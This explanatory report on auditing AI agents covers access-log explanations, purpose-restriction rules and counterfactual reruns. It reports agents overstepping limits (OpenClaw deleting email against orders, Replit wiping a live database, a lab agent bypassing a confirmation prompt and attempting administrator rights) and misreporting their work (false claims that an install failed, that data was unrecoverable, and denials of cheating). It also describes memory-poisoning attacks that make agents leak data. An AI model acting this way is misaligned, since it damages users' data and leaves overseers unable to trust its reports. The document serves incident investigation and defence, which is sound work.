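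Software can compute a database result's provenance, the records the result needed, because a query is an exact set of instructions. But two queries that always return the same answers can differ in provenance. Cheney and colleagues show this with a pair of queries that copy the agency's name from different tables. A language model follows no explicit query, so provenance can trace a note into the model's context but no further.

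### Looking for a reason elsewhere in the database

A hospital auditor has a similar problem, because no database contains a nurse's reasoning either. But Fabbri and LeFevre observe that the hospital has usually recorded a reason for each access somewhere other than the log. If a patient, Alice, had an appointment with Dr Dave, the appointments table connects her to him and explains why he opened her record. They define an explanation as a path through the database from the patient to the user who opened the record. "Alice had an appointment with someone else" doesn't explain Dr Dave's access, because it doesn't lead to him.

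Each general type of path is a template, which one can write as a database query and run on the whole log. Their software searches for templates that account for many accesses, and an administrator reviews the templates it finds before using them.

They tried this on a week of data from the University of Michigan Health System, with about 4.5 million accesses by 12,000 users to the records of 124,000 patients. Four simple templates explained 90 per cent of accesses: an appointment with the user, a visit with the user, a document written by the user, or an earlier access by the same user. The earlier-access template accounted for most of these. When a user opened a patient's record for the first time in the log, the other three templates together explained only about 11 per cent of cases.

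Nurses account for much of the shortfall, since patients make appointments with doctors. Department codes didn't make up for this, because the hospital gave nurses and doctors who worked together different codes. Fabbri and LeFevre inferred working groups from the log itself. They linked users who had opened the same patient's record, giving the link more weight if few other people had opened it, and then used a clustering program to divide the users into groups. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students on rotation there that week.

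With these groups added, the templates explained over 94 per cent of all accesses on the last day of the log. When the researchers also included lab, medication and radiology orders, the longer templates explained about 73 per cent of first accesses. An auditor could now read an explanation for the nurse's access on Monday: the nurse works with Dr Dave, who had an appointment with the patient.

Fabbri and LeFevre tested how often the method explains accesses that never had a reason by adding an equal number of fake accesses, made by pairing users and patients at random. With the broadest useful groups, more than 90 per cent of the first accesses that the templates explained were real. This fell to 66 per cent when they also included the lab, medication and radiology orders.

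Random pairs are also an easy test, because a randomly chosen employee rarely has any connection to a randomly chosen patient. People who snoop tend to choose someone they know, or a celebrity on their own ward. In the celebrity's case, the nurse's ward assignment explains the access whether or not the nurse needed to open the record. The template for earlier accesses makes this worse, because if a nurse looks up a neighbour on Monday and again on Tuesday, it counts the first access as an explanation for the second.

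The method also leaves some proper accesses unexplained. The departments with the most unexplained accesses included anaesthesiology, health information management, and a nursing service that helps with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. The data did not include the reason each of those nurses had treated a patient. Even if the templates explained 94 per cent of the whole week's accesses, about 270,000 would remain unexplained, most of them probably innocent. The method is therefore more useful for choosing which accesses to examine first than for determining who did wrong. An explanation shows that a legitimate reason for the access existed, but not that the employee acted on it.

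### Purpose as part of a plan

*Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) gives a definition of purpose that an auditor can compute. An act is for a purpose if the actor chose it as part of a plan for achieving that purpose. The plan may fail, so a physician who orders a test to reach a diagnosis has ordered it for diagnosis even if the test turns out to be useless. The act also need not be the only way to succeed. If a physician could either order a scan or consult a specialist to reach the diagnosis, either act would be for diagnosis. But the act must contribute something. If the physician could have left out a step and reached an equally good diagnosis, the step was redundant and was not for diagnosis.

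To apply the definition, the auditor describes the actor's situation as a decision problem. This consists of the possible states, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a score *r* for how far each action serves the permitted purpose. An optimal plan maximises the expected value of

r<sub>0</sub> + γr<sub>1</sub> + γ²r<sub>2</sub> + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards worth less. The auditor then compares two sets: the sequences of events that could have produced the log, and the sequences that an optimal plan with no redundant steps could produce. If the sets have nothing in common, the actor broke the rule. If they overlap, the audit is inconclusive.

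In the paper's example, a physician takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends the patient's record to a private practice that the physician owns, which analyses X-rays. The rules allow the physician to send the record only for treatment. Nine times in ten the X-ray is clear and the physician can make a diagnosis immediately. Otherwise the physician has to send the record to the practice, whose analysis leads to a diagnosis 80 per cent of the time. A diagnosis scores 12 and everything else scores 0. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, diagnosing from a clear X-ray at the next step is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending the record first delays the diagnosis by a step and makes it worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so no optimal plan for treatment includes sending a clear X-ray to the practice.

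| What the log contains | Could an optimal plan for treatment produce it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray, record sent, diagnosis | No | Violation |
| Unclear X-ray, record sent, diagnosis | Yes | Inconclusive |
| X-ray, record sent, diagnosis, with no note of whether the X-ray was clear | Yes, if it was unclear | Inconclusive |

The second log doesn't clear the physician, because someone who wanted only the practice's fee would also have sent the record at that point and could have finished the diagnosis afterwards without losing anything. The last row describes the usual situation with an access log and follows from how the paper treats incomplete logs. The entries show who opened or sent a record but not what the physician knew at the time, so an auditor can't use the rule to find a violation, however greedy the physician was.

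For this reason, many hospitals would forbid such referrals or require a second opinion, according to *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011), an earlier version of the work. If an auditor can't tell a good motive from a bad one, it may be better to remove the opportunity to act on a bad one.

An auditor can use a log to prove a breach of an "only for treatment" rule, but never compliance with it. The reverse is true of a rule that forbids a purpose, such as a policy that physicians must not refer patients for profit. If no optimal plan for profit could have produced the log, the log proves that the physician obeyed. Any other log is inconclusive, so the auditor can never prove a breach.

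Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their definition matches what people mean by purpose. They analysed answers from 187 participants recruited online. Each participant read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a policy that allows this only for treatment. The versions differed in the case worker's aim and in whether the treatment worked.

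| Case worker's aim | Treatment | "Obeyed the policy" | "Did not obey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To treat the patient | Succeeded | 97% | 2% |
| To treat the patient | Failed | 95% | 4% |
| To cut costs | Succeeded | 24% | 71% |
| To cut costs | Failed | 17% | 79% |

Participants judged mainly by the plan, which counts against older auditing methods that treat an act as a violation if it failed to advance the purpose. The outcome still had a small effect, since participants were somewhat more forgiving of the cost-cutter when the patient got better. The researchers acknowledge that the stories may have exaggerated the importance of planning by mentioning it. The survey supports the definition but doesn't make it easier to apply, because participants were told what the case worker wanted, and an auditor can't read that in a log.

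The definition has trouble with actors who pursue two purposes at once. In the 2011 version, a man from Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would drive to either one alone, but he has time for both only if he flies. Without the meeting he would not have flown to Washington, and without the lecture he would not have flown to New York. A simple counterfactual test therefore makes each flight for both purposes, and suggests that the conference in Washington should help pay for his flight to New York. The authors found that conclusion counterintuitive and left the problem open. (The difficulty of several goals fitting one record returns with models that researchers have trained to have a hidden goal.)

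### Whether the information made a difference

An auditor who knows that someone had a piece of information may still need to find out whether they used it. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, by Tschantz, Datta and Wing, extends the planning approach to this question of influence. Its example is an advertising network that has promised not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. When the network looks up a visitor for other reasons, the database returns the gender as part of a larger record, so a log of the lookup proves that the network accessed the gender but not that it used it.

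The network can show one of three adverts. The first is worth 9 if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the second is worth 7 for everyone, and the third is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man. A network that uses gender will show women the first advert and men the third. One that ignores gender, and expects equal numbers of women and men, will value the first and third at (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 each and show everyone the second. If the log shows women getting the first advert, the network's behaviour doesn't fit a plan that ignores gender.

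This is a calculated version of a counterfactual rerun. The auditor can't make the network forget the visitor's gender, so they work out what an ideal planner without that information would have done. The paper distinguishes between a network that planned without the information and one that only behaved as if it had. An auditor who sees only behaviour can check only for the second. Actually rerunning an agent doesn't require assuming that it plans ideally.

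### Actors who plan badly

The planning approach requires a model of everything the actor could have done, and such models grow quickly. Tschantz and colleagues tested their program on a simplified problem in which a physician decides whether to read patients' records or study general medical literature. When the physician's memory covered only the last three actions, the model had 16,250 states, and a single audit took between 4 and 70 minutes on a small laptop of the time.

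An alternative is to label each event with a purpose in advance and check the labels against the policy. *AudAgent* (2025) does something like this for AI agents. It uses automata, simple machines that step through a sequence of events, to check rules on the collection, purpose, disclosure and retention of data. It includes a proof that the checks are sound and complete for policies of a certain form, provided that its classifications of data types and recipients are accurate. But the automata check annotated events, so an agent's act labeled with the wrong purpose could pass.

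The planning approach also assumes that the actor plans perfectly. Physicians who are tired or unsure sometimes send out an X-ray that they could have read themselves, and under the rule this would count as proof of an improper purpose. The opposite error can occur when a policy forbids a purpose. If a company uses customers' data for marketing but does it clumsily, it isn't following an optimal plan for marketing, so under the rule it would count as having obeyed the policy. Tschantz and colleagues recognised both errors in 2011 and suggested looking more closely at any act that fits no optimal plan for a permitted purpose but does advance the forbidden one.

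Agents often take unnecessary steps. In session 58 of the shop's log, the agent listed the notes in memory before searching them. If the list already showed the disk policy, an optimal plan for freeing disk space would have skipped the search. Under the strict rule, this harmless extra step would prove that the agent was not acting only to free space.

The rule can be corrected to allow for mistakes, but then its verdict is no longer certain. Suppose that 1 physician in 100 refers patients for the fee and sends 90 per cent of clear X-rays to the private practice, while the other 99 send 2 per cent by mistake. If every physician takes the same number of X-rays, then out of 10,000 clear ones the fee-seekers send 90 and the honest physicians send 198. The strict rule would treat the log of any of these 288 referrals as proof of a violation, but only 90 of them (31 per cent) came from fee-seekers.

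That figure depends almost entirely on how often honest physicians make the mistake. A hospital would have to estimate that rate from past cases, but an agent's operator can measure the equivalent by running the agent many times, for example to see how often the shop's agent deletes notes on ordinary nights.

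## An instruction lost from memory and an instruction planted in it

An agent looks disobedient if it deletes emails after its user told it to ask first, or disloyal if it sends its user's data to a stranger. A record of what entered and left its memory can sometimes clear it of such a motive by showing that the user's instruction had dropped out of its context, or that an outsider had written the instruction it followed.

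### The deleted emails

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, described on X how OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, had started deleting her email. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts. She had asked the agent by chat to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software compacted the agent's context into a summary, and in the process, she wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction".

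Her screenshot shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, and by 6:03 she had told it three times to stop. It kept issuing commands, one with a comment about looping until everything old was gone. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed its processes.

The reports differ on the damage. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete them.

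Yue knows first-hand what order she gave and what commands she saw, but the cause is less certain. In the quoted posts she does not explain how she established that compaction had dropped the order. She also mentioned another possible influence, a note telling the agent to be proactive. She had deleted every such note she could find before the incident but thought she might have missed one. VelvetShark, who helps maintain OpenClaw's code, agrees with her diagnosis in *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, explaining that the order existed only in the chat and vanished from the summary, but cites no log from Yue's machine.

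### What would separate forgetting from disobedience

A log of stored items would help little here, because the order was a chat message that nobody had saved as a memory, and a trail like zeroclaw's doesn't record compaction. An investigator needs to know what text the model received just before the first deletion.

OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes a transcript that comes close to providing this. The software only adds to the transcript, and each compaction adds an entry with the summary and a pointer to the first message kept in full. After that, the model receives the summary and the messages from the pointer onwards. If Yue's version kept the same record, an investigator could look for her order in both the summary and those messages.

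Notes on disk need a separate check, because OpenClaw loads some of them into the context regardless of what happens to the chat. A copy of those files from that evening would show whether they still contained a "be proactive" note. OpenClaw can also prompt the agent to save important notes just before compaction, and a log of that step would show whether the agent had saved the order.

The files as they stood the next day could mislead. After the deletions the agent apologised and stored a new rule, which was to show the plan, get approval and only then act. Someone who opened the memory later would find a rule requiring approval and might conclude that the agent had broken it. Only the time of writing shows that the rule came after the deletions. (The apology is weak evidence too, since an agent's account of its own error may be wrong.)

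Yue sent her commands to stop after the deletions had begun, so the earlier compaction cannot have removed those commands. The transcript would show whether the model received them before its next action or only after it had finished. If it received "Do not do that" and kept deleting, compaction might explain why the deletions started, but not why they continued.

An investigator has to look quickly, because OpenClaw by default clears out stale sessions after 30 days. The AI Incident Database created its entry in June, nearly four months after the incident.

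### How often compaction loses an order

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They gave the agent an inbox of 460 emails and tools to read and delete them, and instructed it to suggest deletions but not act until told. When the context passed 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the software compacted it. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

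No agent deleted anything before compaction, but agents deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions afterwards. The researchers then repeated the 100 continuations with the order restated in the first message after compaction. Readers can use the paper's counts to compare summaries that lost the order with summaries that kept it.

| What the agent had after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion |
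|---|---|---|
| Summary without the order | 75 | 28 (37%) |
| Summary with the order | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Either summary, with the order restated | 100 | 13 (13%) |

Losing the order made deletion much more likely, but the agent still deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions without the order, so its absence doesn't fully explain the deletions. The sample is also smaller than the number of sessions suggests, because they branched from only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages. The row for summaries that kept the order is therefore based on only about five summaries.

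The 13 deletions in the last row are the closest to disobedience, because the order was in the context. In one failure, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually deleting eight emails. The summary may have contributed, because in one session that the paper reproduces, it changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. An investigator therefore needs the full summary, since compaction can change the agent's apparent task as well as drop a limit on it.

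The same researchers inserted standing orders into long conversations of other kinds and found that the summaries kept 17 per cent of them on average. Retention was much lower in longer contexts. In one set of agent sessions, it reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 tokens the best open-weight setup kept only 36 per cent of orders given at the start. This fits Yue's experience with a small inbox and a large one.

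These rates make a lost order a plausible explanation whenever an agent breaks an early instruction late in a long session, but they can't show what happened in a particular case. In a remedy from the same paper, a small model reads each user message and copies any standing order to a separate list, which the software appends to the summary. The list kept more than 90 per cent of the orders, and a dated copy would show an investigator which orders the agent still had.

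### Instructions planted from outside

In memory poisoning, an attacker gets text into an agent's memory to steer the agent in a later session. A log that shows only what the agent stored, such as a note to share the user's data, can make the agent look guilty because it seems to have made the rule itself. If the log also records where the text came from, an investigator can see that the source was a web page or a document.

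Earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker had considerable access. AgentPoison (2024) put harmful entries directly into an agent's memory or the collection of documents it searched. In MINJA (2025), the attacker sent queries to the agent. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who can only publish material and wait for a user to give it to an agent.

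In the first stage of their test, a user asked the agent an ordinary question about a text, image or PDF that also contained a hidden instruction to remember a rule. In the second stage, a later session, the user asked for an unrelated office task, such as creating a calendar event. The attack counted as successful if the agent followed the rule and leaked private information while doing the task. The researchers built 360 samples for the first stage and ran all the tests in a simulated workspace. They used two agent programs, OpenClaw and Claude Code, with models from DeepSeek and Qwen, so the Claude Code results don't apply to Anthropic's models.

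| Program and model | Stored the rule | Leaked data in the same session | Leaked data in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.7% | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.4% | 52.2% | 82.5% |
| Claude Code, Qwen3-Max | 61.7% | 6.4% | 70.0% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.6% | 65.8% | 75.8% |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.5% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
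| OpenClaw, Qwen3-Max | 68.1% | 43.3% | 30.8% |

Some rates in the last column are higher than those for storing the rule, so they presumably cover only sessions that began with the rule in memory. If so, and if the two stages are independent, the whole attack would succeed about 55 per cent of the time on Claude Code and 42 per cent on OpenClaw.

With Qwen3-Max on Claude Code, the agent leaked data in 6.4 per cent of first sessions but in 70 per cent of later ones. The agents answered more than 80 per cent of the ordinary questions correctly, so the user had little reason to suspect an attack. An investigator who opened only the session with the leak would find a rule in memory but no evidence of who planted it. That evidence would be in an earlier transcript, which the operator might already have deleted.

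Huang and colleagues also tried a defence based on instructions in the prompt. It reduced the storing of harmful rules in many settings but gave limited protection once a rule was in memory.

### Tracing the act to its source

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes keeping records that would connect the two sessions, a method it calls state-transfer auditing. The software around an agent would write an entry whenever information moves between the context, stored memory, the session history and the outside world. The entries would form a hash chain, and the software would keep them where the agent can't change them.

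Their example is a chain of five failures, in which a lost order and a planted one contribute to the same act.

| Step | What goes wrong | What the log should record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction | The page's address, a hash of its text, and a label marking it as untrusted |
| 2 | The long page triggers compaction, which drops a user's order | The standing orders before and after, and a link to the full transcript |
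| 3 | The agent stores text from the page in memory | Who wrote the item, and which passages it came from |
| 4 | A later session retrieves the item and the agent does something forbidden | The items loaded, the command, the text behind it, and any approval |
| 5 | The software restores the old files, but the model's server keeps data from the abandoned session | Which saved state the software restored, and which server data went with it |

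An investigator works backwards from the forbidden act in step 4. The entry for the act leads to the memory item, the item's entry leads to the passage, and the passage leads to the web page. Separately, the entry for step 2 shows that the agent no longer had the user's order. Together, these findings make it much less likely that the agent came up with the act on its own.

Step 5 complicates the question of access because a complete record of the text sent to a model can omit something that affected its output. To avoid repeating work, a server saves intermediate results from text it has processed in a KV cache. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of open-weight models in which results left over from an abandoned session changed a decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the request no longer contained that session's text. Rebuilding the cache removed the effect in every case.

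Memory systems often merge several notes into one, which can also break the link between a stored item and the page it came from. Another cited study found that merging could keep a claim but lose the limits on how far its source should be trusted, which happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labels can also be too broad. If a summary mixes a user's messages with one untrusted page and takes the lowest trust label, everything in it counts as untrusted, and the label no longer helps to identify the source.

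To test their design, Shah and Kathrotia ran 240 multi-step sequences and planted a fault in half of them. With the full records, their program identified the step where the fault began in 98.3 per cent of the faulty sequences. With only a log of tool calls, it did so in 16.7 per cent. With the full records minus the links between each passage and its source, it did so in 48.3 per cent, so these links matter more than a longer list of actions. The test probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers chose the faults and designed the records to catch faults of that kind. They acknowledge that the design still needs broader testing with live models.

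### Testing one memory item with reruns

A perfect trace shows that the planted note reached the agent before the act, but not that the note caused it. The agent may have read the note and ignored it. With Qwen3-Max on OpenClaw, a stored rule led to a leak in only 31 per cent of later sessions. The agent may also have had another reason to act, such as a request from the user. Or it may already have been working towards the act when it read the note. Agents often search their memory for related notes at that point, as the shop's agent may have done before it deleted the snapshots.

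In an invented example, a company's assistant emails a customer list to an outside accounting firm that is in the company's address book, though nobody asked it to. The log shows that the assistant had just retrieved a note that the firm should receive all customer reports, and that the note came from a PDF sent by a stranger. A counterfactual rerun, in which the assistant runs again without the note, tests whether the note made a difference.

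The investigator restores the state from just before the note entered the context, then runs the assistant 100 times with the note and 100 times with a neutral note of the same length. The neutral note is there in case extra text alone affects the assistant's behavior. Everything else stays the same.

| Version | Sent the list | Likely range of the true rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| With the note | 62 of 100 | 52% to 71% |
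| Without the note | 4 of 100 | 2% to 10% |

The note raised the rate by 58 percentage points, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for so large a gap. The rates also support a conclusion about the original act. Among 100 runs with the note, we would expect about 4 to send the list even without it. At most 4 of the 62 would therefore have happened anyway, and the other 58 depended on the note:

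(62 − 4) / 62 ≈ 94%

If the rerun matches the original situation, there is at least about a 94 per cent chance that, without the note, the assistant would not have sent the list. Sampling error also makes this figure approximate.

The result doesn't show why the assistant followed the note. It may have taken the note for company policy, or it may follow any instruction to share data. The investigator could run the assistant again with the same note clearly marked as a stranger's. If the rate fell sharply, the assistant probably mistook the original note for a legitimate instruction. The reruns also don't show a standing goal, since they all start from one situation. The 4 acts without the note still need attention, because they suggest that this assistant occasionally sends out customer lists unprompted.

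Because the agent's behaviour varies randomly, rerunning it once with the note and once without is an unreliable test. The agent would send the list only in the run with the note, as expected, about 60 per cent of the time (0.62 × 0.96). In another 36 per cent of cases it would not send the list in either run, and the investigator might conclude that the note was harmless.

Other items in memory can hide the effect, just as the travel website's answer survived the loss of either tour. Suppose the stranger's PDF had left two notes with the same instruction:

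| Notes in memory | Sent the list |
|---|---|
| Both | 62 of 100 |
| First only | 61 of 100 |
| Second only | 60 of 100 |
| Neither | 4 of 100 |

An investigator who removed one note at a time would clear both notes. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because ten notes have 1,024 combinations and testing each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs.

Items in memory can also affect an act only in combination. For example, the user may have told the assistant never to send customer data outside the company, and compaction may have dropped that order. If restoring the order also brought the rate down to about 4 in 100, the act depended on both the planted note being there and the order being missing. It would then make no sense to attribute all 58 points to one and none to the other.

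If the provider has withdrawn the model version that acted, reruns on its successor measure only how the successor responds to the note. A large effect would show that the note can steer a similar model, which is useful but indirect evidence about the original. Finding no effect would be even weaker evidence, because the newer model may have learned to resist such notes.

### Rebuilding incidents from public reports

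Outside investigators usually have neither the transcript nor the original model. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to test the causes of incidents without either. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to find public reports and build two versions of each incident, a simulation and a matched control that lacks only the supposed cause. Ordinary code then checks whether the harm occurred, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent claims to have done.

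In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database. According to one report, this happened because development work and the live site shared that database. In the simulation, an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes the live records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which supports the reported cause.

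The researchers collected 253 incidents and built 108 simulations of 96 of them. They reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 simulations, or 89 per cent. This measure is generous because a simulation counts if even one session is harmful.

| Result | Simulations |
|---|---|
| Harm with at least one of five current models | 57 |
| Harm only with older or weaker models, simulation unchanged | 23 |
| Harm after changes to the simulation | 16 |
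| No harm reproduced | 12 |

The difference from the control was statistically clear in 32 of the 57. Across all the simulations, the five current models caused harm in 18 to 33 per cent of incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1 per cent of control sessions.

An investigator with only the five current models might have dismissed the reports behind the 23 simulations that needed older or weaker models. Most of the 16 simulations that needed changes either lacked a detail of the product, such as an interface that automatically loads images in the agent's reply, or allowed the agent too few steps.

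Missing context blocked seven of the last 12. These seven involved destructive commands or cloud operations, and the public reports described the command but little of the conversation and tool results that led to it. In the other five, no model took the reported step. Three of these were escapes from test environments, and nothing in the simulated task gave the agent a reason to attempt one. The other two were attacks using planted instructions, which Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised and refused. Wang and colleagues caution that a failed simulation does not show that a report is false.

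The researchers also reran individual decisions. They stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step, changed one thing in the context, and had the same model choose again five times. The change might be removing the request for that step, adding a warning, or deleting text from a third party. They counted a change as a cause if it at least halved the rate of harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. At least one change passed this test in 118 sessions, and several did in 62. The changes were mostly to the task and its surroundings rather than to stored memories, but the method would be the same for a memory item.

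The most common causes were innocent. Removing the task's request or its pressure reduced the harm in 63 sessions, and in 53 the agent had apparently never seen the danger. But in 42 sessions the model kept choosing the harmful step, and no change halved the rate at which it did so, not even a warning immediately beforehand. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for those sessions, but they don't show that harm was the model's goal.

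The catalogue's real-world cases also suggest caution about inferring hostile motives. Of 72 incidents that caused harm outside tests and demonstrations, 62 had no attacker, and the agent had typically missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. Yue's inbox is among them. AI models assigned these labels from public accounts, which may themselves be wrong about the cause. Instead of relying on such accounts, an operator that has kept the transcript, the memory items and access to the model can rerun its agent from the context in which it acted.

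## Whether an agent's recorded reasons can be trusted

Rerunning an agent takes time and requires the original model. It is easier to have the agent write down its reasons, either in a log field for intent that it fills in at each step or in an explanation after something goes wrong. These entries are about the agent's purpose, which a memory log otherwise shows almost nothing about. But the agent under investigation writes them, and a language model can write a plausible reason for an act whether or not that reason played any part in it.

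### Three explanations for one installation

Cuadros and Maiga (2026), in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent*, describe an incident at a University of Cincinnati laboratory where six agents help with research. The main agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled daily operations, and could run shell commands without any check. An oversight agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the lab's systems.

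The head of the lab asked both agents about a software tool. The main agent recommended "immediate installation". The oversight agent objected that nobody had checked the tool's security, and the head decided against installing it. The oversight agent then ordered the main agent to stand down, and the main agent acknowledged the order.

Six hours later, the head forwarded a social media thread praising the same tool and asked the agent to discuss it and share any insights from the day. The agent replied that the lab's systems were brittle and that the tool was the solution. The head answered "continué", meaning "go on". The agent wrote in Spanish, "with your approval, I will proceed to install", and ran the first command in the same turn.

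The installer paused for confirmation, so the agent reran it with an option that skips that step. This installed 107 add-ons, called skills, and overwrote the registry that listed the lab's own 17. When the tool's login command failed, the agent installed another program for the whole machine. The login failed again because another package was missing. The agent tried to install that package with administrator rights, but the system blocked the attempt. The head noticed twelve minutes after forwarding the thread and told the agent to stop, which it did.

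The oversight agent found and removed the machine-wide program the next day, but missed the 107 skills and the overwritten registry, which a fuller review found three days after the incident.

By then the main agent had begun to give differing explanations.

| When | The agent's explanation |
|---|---|
| Right after the order to stop | It had taken "continué" as approval |
| 18 hours later, unprompted, to the oversight agent | The installation had failed because a package was missing |
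| In a later debrief led by the head | The thread had persuaded it, and it had already decided to install |

The message to the oversight agent is factually wrong, since the shell log shows that the skills and the machine-wide program did install. Anyone relying on the message would have had little reason to search the disk. The log is consistent with both of the other explanations, which differ on the agent's purpose. The agent may have misread a word and thought it had permission, or it may have already decided what to do and been looking for an excuse.

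The agent produced the debrief, which sounds the most candid, in answer to questions from someone who had already told it that the installation was unapproved. In the debrief, the agent describes what its flawed logic "was likely", which suggests that it was reconstructing its reasoning. It also dates the oversight agent's decision both to earlier the same day and to "yesterday". Cuadros and Maiga treat the debrief as a generated narrative and list the evidence for each of their claims separately. The table below draws on that list.

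| Claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent installed 107 skills | Shell log and directory listing | Record |
| It overwrote the registry | The file before and after | Record |
| It tried to use administrator rights | Shell log | Record |
| It announced approval and acted in one turn | Conversation log | Record |
| "Continué" meant "keep talking" | Conversation log and the head's speaking habits | Record plus context |
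| The thread had six persuasive features | The researchers' coding afterwards | Interpretation |
| The thread outweighed the order to stand down | The agent's debrief | Self-report |

Cuadros and Maiga suggest that a general instruction to be resourceful outweighed the specific ban once the thread had made the tool look attractive. They acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the agent already favoured the tool and nothing in its permissions stopped it. One incident can't show which explanation is right, so they call for an experiment that varies the thread and keeps everything else the same.

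Six hours before the installation, the agent acknowledged the order to stand down, but this does not prove that the order was still in its context during the installation. If the order had dropped out, as Yue's instruction apparently did, "overrode" would be the wrong word. Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident, which is a reason to give the logs more weight than the interpretation.

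### Apologies and denials

When Replit's agent deleted a live database in July 2025, it gave an explanation with the opposite tone. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with the agent and had told it to make no more changes. When he asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" and called the deletion a catastrophic failure, which many readers took as a confession.

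The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway and succeeded, so that claim was false. Nobody could check the agent's claim about panic in the same way. Routine tests run on the live database, the cause that Wang, Alam and colleagues reproduced in simulation, could account for the deletion without any panic.

Models also deny things they have done. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI could tell the denials were false because it had searched the models' work with an automated monitor. It describes its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases.

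An agent's apology can overstate its guilt, and a denial or technical excuse can understate it. The agent writes these after the event, when the conversation already contains an angry user's message or an investigator's question that can influence its answer. An entry written before the act at least avoids that influence.

### Comparing the agent's entry with a second record

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose a log in which the agent records, at each step, its intent, what it concluded from the result, and how that changes its plan. In their example, an agent investigating a database failure states that it will check the database's network address to rule out a network fault. It concludes that the address works and moves on to the listeners, the programs that accept connections.

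Some argue that investigators can't reliably recover an agent's reason for an action from its tool calls afterwards. Two agents could make identical calls to check the listeners, one because it is working through every layer of the system and the other because the error message pointed there.

Vispute and Kadam accept that the agent may invent its reasons, so they add a second record that it can't alter. Separate programs intercept its requests to tools, its shell commands and its changes to files. After the session, a script compares this second record with the agent's entries to find actions the agent left out, made up or described wrongly, and calculates a score from 0 to 1. The comparison is designed to catch errors like one in their own deployment, where an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn.

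The paper's only measurement is a rough estimate that a stylised ten-step investigation would need 25 to 130 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 560 kilobytes for a common method that saves the agent's whole state at every step. The researchers have not yet tested accuracy. They plan to score many investigations with the script, have experts rate the stated intent in 50 random steps, and check whether agents that say they will rule out a network fault actually test for one.

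Even if those tests go well, the comparison will verify an agent's actions better than its motives. Suppose that when the shop's agent removed the note about the import error, it had written "Deleting this note because the error is fixed" in an intent field on line 6 of its log.

| Part of the entry | What an investigator can compare it with |
|---|---|
| The agent deleted the note | The intercepted command |
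| The error was fixed | The order database at that time |
| The agent deleted the note because the error was fixed | Nothing in either record |

If the orders were still damaged, the stated reason was at best a mistake. If they were sound, the reason could be true, but an agent that wanted to hide its earlier error could have written the same sentence. An investigator can still test the stated reason with a counterfactual rerun in which the error plainly remains. If the agent deletes notes because errors are fixed, it should keep the note in that rerun.

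Vispute and Kadam defend self-reported reasons by pointing out that audits rely on doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions, which are also self-reported. The comparison works better for patterns than for single incidents. If an agent's stated reasons usually predict its next steps, an operator who reviews thousands of runs can learn from them even though some are invented. But someone investigating a single deletion doesn't know whether the reason recorded for it was invented.

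### Testing whether reasoning text discloses an influence

A chain of thought might be better evidence than an intent field, because the model uses the text while working out its answer. To test this, researchers need cases where they already know what influenced the model.

Chen and colleagues designed such a test in 2025. They did a small counterfactual rerun, giving a model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one option. If the model switched to that option when the hint was present, the hint had probably changed its answer. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentioned the hint. They used six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata and an answer the model was not authorised to have.

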